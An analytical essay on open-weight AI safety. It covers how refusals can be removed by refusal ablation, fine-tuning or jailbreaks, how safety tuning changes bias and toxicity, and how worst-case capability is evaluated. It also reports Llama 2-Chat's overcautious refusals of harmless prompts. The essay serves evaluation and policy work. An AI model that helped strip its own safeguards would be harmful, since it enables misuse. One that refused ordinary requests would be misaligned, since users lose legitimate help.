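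Whichever version the actor chooses, running it may be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would need 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has.

Running costs are a weaker obstacle than the size of the model files suggests, because an actor can rent computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost of a long simulated cyberattack in which a model processes 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These prices are for shared services, which spread hardware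 costs over many customers, so someone who rented a private server to avoid scrutiny would probably pay more, particularly for a short job.

Running costs are also a poor argument for the tuned model's safeguards. If an actor can't afford to run the model, the model's refusals are irrelevant. The formula includes this cost in every route, so it can deter people even when there is no safeguard.

High running costs indirectly help safeguards by pushing people towards commercial services that host the model, which can filter requests and close accounts. An actor who can afford only a hosted model may therefore face effective safeguards, but these come from the host rather than the tuned model. They work only if every affordable service offering a sufficiently capable model enforces them.

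### People whom inconvenience stops

The formula describes someone who knows all the options and works out which is easiest. Many people who consider misusing a model don't do this. They may act on impulse, know little about AI or lose interest when something doesn't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. It also says that removing a model from hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

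The best evidence that inconvenience matters comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of discussions about AI among cybercriminals. Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "dark AI" services, which they generally described as jailbroken models and often claimed to have retrained on criminal material. One forum user scoffed that anyone could get equally good results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Forum members increasingly discussed jailbreaking mainstream models instead, but after late 2024 they became frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. The researchers conclude that guardrails are making it harder for beginners to use AI in cybercrime at scale.

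This evidence is mainly about hosted models. When a jailbreak stops working after a week, the developer has probably changed something on its own servers, which it can't do to a copy on someone else's computer. A supporter of the argument could therefore accept the whole study and still argue that refusals in downloadable weights are ineffective.

But many beginners evidently kept struggling with ChatGPT and its competitors even though capable open-weight models were available to download throughout that period. Perhaps they didn't know about the alternatives, couldn't run them or didn't think they were good enough. Whatever the reason, their easiest practical route was harder than premise 4 suggests. Forum discussions may exaggerate how many beginners struggled, since people who got a model working at home had less reason to ask for help.

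Beginners don't need to alter a model if a comparable one with weaker safeguards is just as easy to use. Many forum users had already noticed that DeepSeek refused less than American models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

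Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, though the network had no active defenders.

A persistent beginner who meets strict refusals may therefore switch to a competitor's model rather than give up. The refusals are still worth keeping. The impulsive individual in the table was deterred because switching models cost the equivalent of $300 in money and effort, and a developer that made its own popular model fully compliant would have removed that obstacle. But how much one company's safeguards achieve depends partly on how well other companies safeguard models of similar ability.

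### Which actors the argument covers

With premises 1 and 2 amended, the argument is convincing when applied to organised and persistent actors. These include groups that can alter a model themselves, and people with a serious criminal purpose who can find and run a derivative. Large 4's refusal rate of 96.6% is almost no evidence about what such people could do with a downloaded copy.

The argument doesn't cover people who act on impulse, beginners who stick with the most convenient chatbot, or those who depend on a host with effective filters. Refusals probably prevent some misuse by the first two groups. How much they prevent with open-weight models is unclear, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of measures against misuse of such models as a key evidence gap. The protection is also fragile, because a single easy-to-run derivative can undo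 it.

Withholding the base weights would close only one of the four routes, so it would not defeat the argument. The developer would still have to make each of the other routes cost more than the actor would pay. That was true of the fraud gang in the table only because altering the tuned model cost it $12,000, an invented figure. If the safeguards were cheap to undo, the gang would alter the tuned model and probably get a better assistant than it could have made from the base. OpenAI examined this possibility in its adversarial tests of gpt-oss, which it released without base weights.

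Whether to release the base weights would matter much more if developers learned to build safeguards that remain hard to remove. Publishing an unguarded base model of similar ability would then waste most of that work. For now, adding the base weights to a release will usually increase the risk of misuse only slightly, because the tuned weights already give malicious actors a more capable model that is nearly as easy to misuse as the base model.

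## Bias and other unintended harms

The argument about malicious actors applies only when somebody wants the harmful output, and in many cases nobody does. An employer who uses a language model to summarise job applications usually doesn't want it to mark down women, and a student who asks about vaccines doesn't want to be told a popular myth. Safety fine-tuning can reduce these unintended harms even if the developer has also published a base model without safeguards.

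### Why a better default helps

A malicious actor takes the easiest route to a model that complies, but the student isn't looking for one, so it doesn't matter how easy that route is. In the earlier formula, the most the student would spend to escape the safeguard is zero. cfoster0 had people like the student in mind when arguing that Meta tuned Llama 2 for everyday users.

Most people also use software as it comes. Suppose that people have *N* conversations with an assistant. In a share *d* of them they use the tuned model as shipped, and in the rest they use a version without safety tuning, which causes harm more often. If *h* is the rate of harm for each version, the expected number of harmful conversations is

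*N* × [*d* × *h*(tuned) + (1 − *d*) × *h*(untuned)]

Suppose, with invented rates, that 0.2% of conversations with a safety-tuned model cause harm, compared with 2% for the untuned model. If 95% of a million conversations use the tuned model and the rest use the untuned one, about 2,900 cause harm, compared with 20,000 if the developer had done no safety tuning. The tuning prevents more than 85% of the harm, even though anyone could have undone it.

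This works because the people who leave the default don't do so to cause harm. Among persistent malicious actors, those who want harmful output are the ones who switch, so *d* is close to zero for them and making the tuned model safer has almost no effect.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

Touvron and colleagues ran three automatic tests on both the base and chat models of Llama 2. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. ToxiGen prompts a model with sentences about 13 minority groups, and a classifier labels the output as toxic or not. BOLD prompts a model with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people of different races, genders, religions, political ideologies and professions, and a program scores the sentiment of the resulting text from −1 (negative)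 to 1 (positive).

| Measure | 7B base | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative answers | 33.29% | 57.04% | 50.18% | 64.14% |
| ToxiGen: toxic outputs | 21.25% | 0.00% | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| BOLD: sentiment, African Americans | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| BOLD: sentiment, European Americans | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| BOLD: gap between highest and lowest of four racial groups | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

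The base models' toxicity varied by demographic group. The 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text for 33% of prompts about Mexicans and 17% of prompts about Chinese people. Both rates were zero in the chat model.

The bias result is harder to interpret because tuning made the models more positive about almost everyone, which doesn't mean they treat people equally. The gap between racial groups more than halved in the largest model but barely changed in the smallest. Tuning even raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average sentiment on prompts about fascism from −0.17 to 0.16.

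These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions. In Meta's figures for two rival 7-billion-parameter models, MPT and Falcon, the tuned versions still produced toxic text for 16% and 8% of ToxiGen prompts, compared with 22% and 15% for the base versions. Learning to follow instructions evidently doesn't eliminate toxicity by itself, so Meta's safety work probably accounts for much of Llama 2's improvement.

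A score near zero also depends on the test. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) retested the smallest Llama 2 chat model and also found no toxic output on ToxiGen, but the model produced toxic text for about 6% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test and got toxic responses from Meta's newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 39.5% of the time. The prompts and scoring may have differed, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Meta's models got worse. Because results depend on the test, 0.01% is not the rate at which ordinary users would encounter toxic text.

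Touvron and colleagues caution that benchmarks such as BOLD were mostly designed for pretrained models. BOLD's prompts are six to nine words long, so they can't test how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

### Comparisons of newer models

Llama 2's results are more than three years old. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on toxic and non-toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, tuning reduced the toxicity rate from 20.3% to 2.6% for Llama and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral. On toxic prompts, it reduced the rate from 98.8% to 62.8% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79.3% for Mistral. The paper describes these rates as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the maximum scores it reports for the same models, so they are more likely the share of prompts that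 led to toxic text.

Tuning therefore helped most when the prompt was harmless, which suits ordinary users. The tuned models still responded to abusive prompts with abuse most of the time.

The evidence on stereotypes is more mixed. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) tested base and tuned versions of nine model families, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in Spanish and Catalan. Many of the questions describe two people without giving enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions. For example, 40 stereotyped and 25 anti-stereotyped answers to 100 questions would give a score of 0.15.

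Every model had a positive overall bias score. Bias generally increased with model size, more clearly among the base models, so tuning may have reduced it somewhat. However, the smallest models scored low partly because they failed to understand the questions.

*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models had higher bias scores than their untuned counterparts on a Japanese test. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied three small models. Post-training increased stereotyping about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The parts of each model that contributed to its bias stayed much the same. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models displayed when prompts mentioned demographic groups and occupations. Tuning generally raised the scores but did not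 much change how the groups ranked.

Bias also depends on the kind of tuning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found more stereotyping in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in comparable instruct models. A company that switches from the instruct version of a model to the reasoning version can't assume that the earlier bias results still apply.

Tuning seems to reduce openly toxic language quite reliably, but it reduces stereotyping only sometimes. Most of the comparisons between base and tuned models use models far smaller than the leading releases of late 2026. Outsiders can't easily repeat these comparisons on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro because the developers don't appear to have published the base weights.

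### Bias that tuning hides

A model can also learn to avoid offensive statements about a group while still treating its members worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this without mentioning race. They gave models pairs of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and compared how strongly each model associated the writer of each version with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

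To examine the effect of training on human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which wasn't trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. Other people had rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the average rating of the models' top adjectives was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

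The paper's discussion describes models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice. Its comparison doesn't support that, since neither the strength nor the unfavourability of the covert stereotypes changed significantly. The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias decreased. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

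Later studies suggest the problem has persisted in newer models, although none of these results isolates the effect of tuning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models all predicted Standard English more readily than African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, again matched stereotypical traits to tweets in the two dialects. The bias was worse when the model saw both tweets together, and worse still when the prompt named the dialects. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

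*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. Tuning cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Tuning raised the rate of biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model.

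The researchers suggest that the tuned model read "black" and "white" as colours, so its training to avoid racism had no effect. In a smaller tuned model, changing the internal activations to make race more prominent reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.

Their explanation also makes the 91.4% figure less alarming. If the model treated "black" as a colour, it may have reproduced an old association between blackness and evil that has little to do with how it would treat a Black person. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the tuned model scored 38.5%, below the neutral level. A hiring tool is more likely to process names than the word "black" on its own.

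Refusals can also hide bias. If a model declines to say which of two people is more likely to be a criminal, a fairness test may record no bias. *Silenced Biases* (2025) suppressed refusals in ten models by altering their internal activations, and found biases that had not appeared in the models' normal answers. Refusing protects against bias when a user only asks that question directly, but it helps less if an application asks the model to score the same two people without mentioning crime.

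### Harm from excessive caution

Safety tuning can also harm people by making a model less useful to them. As Meta added more safety data, Llama 2-Chat refused more harmless requests. It wrongly refused at most 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but up to 27% of a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. One version refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it mistook the sweet for a drug.

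These mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 the same tasks while varying how the user revealed an identity. The models refused more often when the user said "I'm Black". They almost never refused requests in African American or Singaporean dialect, but their answers to these were less sanitised and more negative, particularly about politics and religion.

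However, the dialect prompts were crude. The researchers wrote one introduction for each dialect with help from a language model, and the African American version began with "Yo". The results show how models respond to conspicuous dialect cues, but may not show how models treat people who naturally write in those dialects.

Filtering the pretraining data has a similar drawback. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of documents in the major datasets examined. Meta chose not to remove toxic material from Llama 2's training data, partly to avoid what its researchers call "accidental demographic erasure". They also wanted the model to be useful for detecting hate speech, and found that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples during safety tuning.

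Touvron and colleagues speculate that this decision is why the base models were no less toxic than their competitors. It was reasonable for the chat model, since Meta could tune most of the toxicity away. But it means more work for developers who start from the base model, and Meta told them to deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning.

### Developers who change the default

People who use a tutoring app or a bank's chatbot use whatever default the company deployed. If the company built its assistant from a base model, its customers don't get the developer's safety tuning. The base model's biases may still affect them, since *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that post-training left the sources of bias largely in place.

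Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause related failures in all the applications that use it, and the developer can't fix those failures centrally.

A company that starts from the tuned model can also damage its safeguards by accident while trying to make the model more useful. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) report that models answered significantly more harmful requests after training on several popular, harmless datasets. (Their policy brief, published by Stanford University, calls the model before customisation the "base model", although it is a tuned model in the sense used here.)

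Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this much more extensively in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the main experiment, in which they used LoRA to train seven models three times on each dataset.

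| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Each training run used only 1,600 examples. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instruction data, and with up to 84% after full fine-tuning. When asked how to rob a bank, the model refused both before training and after training on mathematics, but after training on Alpaca it began with advice on researching the bank's security.

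A company can't rely on choosing a safe type of data, because training on the mathematics problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo 2. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the rate of harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models could still recognise harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked about as well in all 138 fine-tuned models as it had in the original. At the last position before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The model still contained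 the information that a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on whether it refused.

These experiments measured compliance with requests for help with things like robbery, so they are not direct evidence that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more biased. But they show that a company can lose much of a safeguard without noticing, particularly if it tests only whether the model has improved at the new task.

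### Four cases on the boundary

The same kind of output can be an accident in one case and the purpose in another.

| Case | Does the user want the harmful output? | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly by accident | No | Yes |
| An employer chooses the tool because it discriminates | Yes | No |
| A propagandist wants hateful text | Yes | No |
| A distressed user receives dangerous advice | Usually not | Usually |

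In the first case, the employer wants the best applicants and would welcome a fairer tool. Better tuning can help if it addresses the relevant bias. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were less likely to match speakers of African American English to jobs, especially jobs requiring a degree, such as professor or economist. Ranking applicants also involves comparing them, and Kondapally and Smerdon found that the bias was worse in comparisons. The employer could learn almost nothing about either problem from a low toxicity score.

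The second employer may use the same software and reject the same applicants. But if the developer released a fairer version, this employer could keep the old one, instruct the model to discriminate, or build a tool from the base weights. The argument about malicious actors therefore applies to this employer, even though a safety report would probably list the harm under "bias".

Many employers may fall between these two. Suppose a manager notices that the tool favours people from certain neighbourhoods and doesn't care, but isn't trying to discriminate and wouldn't spend an afternoon restoring the bias if an update removed it. A better default still protects the applicants, because the exception requires only that nobody will make an effort to defeat the safeguard.

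A base model that readily continues hateful text suits a propagandist. Llama 2-Chat's near-zero toxicity score on ToxiGen is good for users who might otherwise encounter unprovoked abuse, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the base model to produce abuse in bulk.

A distressed user may be looking for comfort, or for advice on dieting or medication, and is poorly placed to judge whether the answer is safe. In its guidelines for Llama 2-Chat, Meta instructed the people writing training examples to address any immediate danger first, which helps users who would never have thought to ask for that. Someone determined to self-harm might look for a way around a refusal, but many people in a crisis act on impulse, and even a weak obstacle could give them time to reconsider.

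Tuning may also put some users at risk. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers in response to cues such as a suggested answer. Four of the five base models did so at most 4% as often as their tuned counterparts. Tuned models may simply be more responsive to everything in a prompt. Still, a model that readily adopts a user's suggestion could be dangerous to someone who has convinced themselves that they should stop taking their medicine.

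These cases depend on the user's intent rather than the topic, because intent determines what people do when a safeguard blocks them. A single topic such as "hate" covers both a propagandist's leaflets and an insult that a chatbot produces unprompted.

### Who can rely on a safety report

A safety report on the tuned model is evidence of how the model behaves for people who use it unmodified, in roughly the way the testers did, and who don't want harmful output. If an English-speaking office runs Llama 2-Chat as shipped, Meta's results give it good reason to expect little openly hateful text. They give it much weaker reason to expect that the model will be fair to the people it is used to assess, who have no say in which model the office runs.

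A company that builds on the base weights needs its own safety tests, because the developer tested a different model. A company that fine-tunes the tuned model can start from the developer's results, but should repeat the tests on the version it intends to deploy. It should also test again every time it retrains, even if the data hasn't changed, because the random seed mattered a lot in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

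## Measuring what the weights can do without safeguards

A malicious actor who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and then train it further. Anyone assessing misuse therefore needs to know what the model can do after each step.

### Three scores for one release

Suppose a tester gives a model an exam on dangerous biology or hacking. Three scores matter:

- The as-released score is what the tuned model gets with its safeguards in place.
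- The unguarded score is what it gets once someone has removed the safeguards without teaching it anything new.
- The worst-case score is what it gets after a capable adversary has also trained it to do better at the subject.

The safety gap is the unguarded score minus the as-released score. The table gives invented results for two models on an exam of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
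| Questions refused as released | 100 | 0 |
| As-released score | 0 | 20 |
| Unguarded score | 70 | 20 |
| Worst-case score | 82 | 45 |
| **Safety gap** | **70** | **0** |

With its refusals removed, Model A is much more capable than Model B, although the as-released scores make Model B look more dangerous. Model A scored zero only because it refused every question, and counting correct answers doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance.

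In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss long-form questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology outscored the experts.

If the developer has also published base weights, evaluators should test both the base model and the tuned model with its refusals removed, and use the higher result as the unguarded score. For recent releases, the tuned model will probably score higher.

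### FAR.AI's study of the safety gap

The research organisation FAR.AI built software to estimate the gap and tried it on eleven tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures knowledge and willingness separately. It tests knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but people with dangerous expertise would tend to know the answers. The toolkit also records whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that would otherwise refuse is still scored on its knowledge.

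To measure willingness, the researchers wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of a language model, and used another model to judge whether each response complied. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model that answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of dangerous requests and 0.76 if it complies with 95%.

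The researchers removed safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. The table applies their formula to the published biology results. It uses the refusal ablation results for every model except the largest, for which the researchers managed only fine-tuning.

| Model | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
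|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

(Rounding explains why two of the gaps differ by 0.01 from the subtraction.)

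The paper concludes that the gap widens as models get larger. This is true of the Qwen models up to 32 billion parameters and of the smaller Llama models, but the Llama gap is widest at 8 billion. As released, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused nearly every dangerous biology request, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 18% of them. An earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 39%, so its gap was only 0.50, although it was just as capable once its refusals were gone.

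The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards worked. In the Qwen family, more than half of the increase in the gap from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion-parameter model came from the larger model refusing more often. A developer could narrow the gap by making its model refuse less, but this wouldn't make the model safer. The score without safeguards is more useful than the gap for judging the risk from people who will remove the safeguards.

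The unguarded scores rise fairly steadily with model size, except for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. It had the highest accuracy (85%) but complied with only 80% of dangerous requests after fine-tuning, while the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 99% after refusal ablation. The largest model probably scored lower because the researchers had difficulty removing its refusals, and a more persistent adversary might remove more of them.

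Removing safeguards hardly affected the models' knowledge. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 73% before refusal ablation and 74% after. The quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions went from 93% to 92% after ablation, but fell to 70% when the model was instead fine-tuned on harmful examples. An adversary who uses refusal ablation therefore loses very little capability. These results support the view that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, at least for models with ordinary safeguards. The experiments did not include models designed to resist tampering.

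The formula is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing among four options. The formula also treats a model's accuracy on dangerous questions as equal to its accuracy on the harmless ones in WMDP, which could overstate the danger. The unguarded models here are altered versions of tuned models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the software is designed for models that can chat and may need adapting for base models.

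### OpenAI's worst-case evaluation of gpt-oss

FAR.AI's researchers removed safeguards but didn't try to make the models better at anything dangerous. OpenAI tried to do both before it released gpt-oss, because it wanted to know the most harm an adversary could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues argue that developers had been estimating the harm from open-weight releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, a measure that applies only to the version they released.

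The imagined adversary has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but it can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played this role itself, using its best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters.

The budget is large even compared with the cost of making the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. This adversary may therefore differ from a developer more in expertise, data and money for failed experiments than in the ability to pay for one training run.

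OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts but kept its general abilities. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. It kept all of these models private. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, a third area it monitors, because it thought gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level for this kind of training to matter.

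OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI also tested three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what releasing gpt-oss would add to the models anyone could already download.

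### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The table combines results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | The five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; similar to all three open rivals |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below 80%; similar to Kimi K2 |
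| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%; the median expert scores 42% | Below both; slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures from experts' own work | 36.4% | Below the experts; clearly above the open rivals |

The trained model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had created extra training data to improve that skill. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't help either.

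The trained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 also scores higher on tacit knowledge. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so a one-point difference means little.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. The adversarially trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average across four exams, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and tried to provoke harmful output by hand. OpenAI reports that, overall, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include.

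Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Someone with far less than a seven-figure budget could do much the same. A cheap test of gpt-oss without refusals and with a browser would therefore have revealed much of what the expensive worst-case test did.

### Cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag puzzles and five simulated networks. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The simulated networks required a longer series of steps. OpenAI trained the model on easier puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

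The training made little difference. The model's score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and ended up 3 percentage points below o3's. No model could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

Because gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, there was no safety gap to close. A browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts, and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, not from a lack of security knowledge.

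Repeated attempts could partly make up for the model's low success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws on its own computers. An intruder who failed hundreds of times on a live network would probably attract attention.

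### What OpenAI concluded, and what it may have missed

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either area, even after adversarial training. According to the paper, the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

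OpenAI trained gpt-oss adversarially before comparing it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but it didn't train those open rivals the same way or give them all the same tools. This makes the conclusion safer, since a rival that matches the trained gpt-oss without adversarial training would presumably do at least as well with it. But gpt-oss came out clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI can't tell how much of that lead would remain if all the models had the same training and tools.

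A more serious problem is that each developer can make the same comparison in turn. If ten successive releases each score 3 points higher than the best existing open model, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

The conclusion about the absolute level depends almost entirely on o3. If OpenAI was right that o3 is below the threshold, a model that is no better than o3 probably is too. But outsiders can't check how far below it o3 was. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the methods before the release, asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them. As with Zhang's adversary profiles, setting thresholds in advance is reassuring only if outsiders can see them.

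METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. However, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the report. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

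METR also notes that OpenAI didn't ask its reviewers to consider an actor with more resources than the one in its threat model, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains the released model for legitimate research and publishes the more capable version.

Even within the threat model, OpenAI may not have found the worst case. Its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the models simple tools, although other researchers have had better results with systems that divide an attack among several agents. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that might slow a real attacker, and a model can do well on those without being much help in a laboratory. Some of the margins of error were several points wide.

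### Why a test at release gives only a lower bound

Some of these weaknesses affect any test of published weights. The earlier formula rated a safeguard by the lowest safety score among the modified weights that an adversary has the resources to produce. Worst-case capability is the highest capability among those same weights, given the methods, data and tools available at the time.

An adversary can use the base model as it is or modify it, so the worst-case capability is at least that of the unmodified model and of any modified version the testers produce. Apart from random error in the tests, the capability they measure is therefore a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

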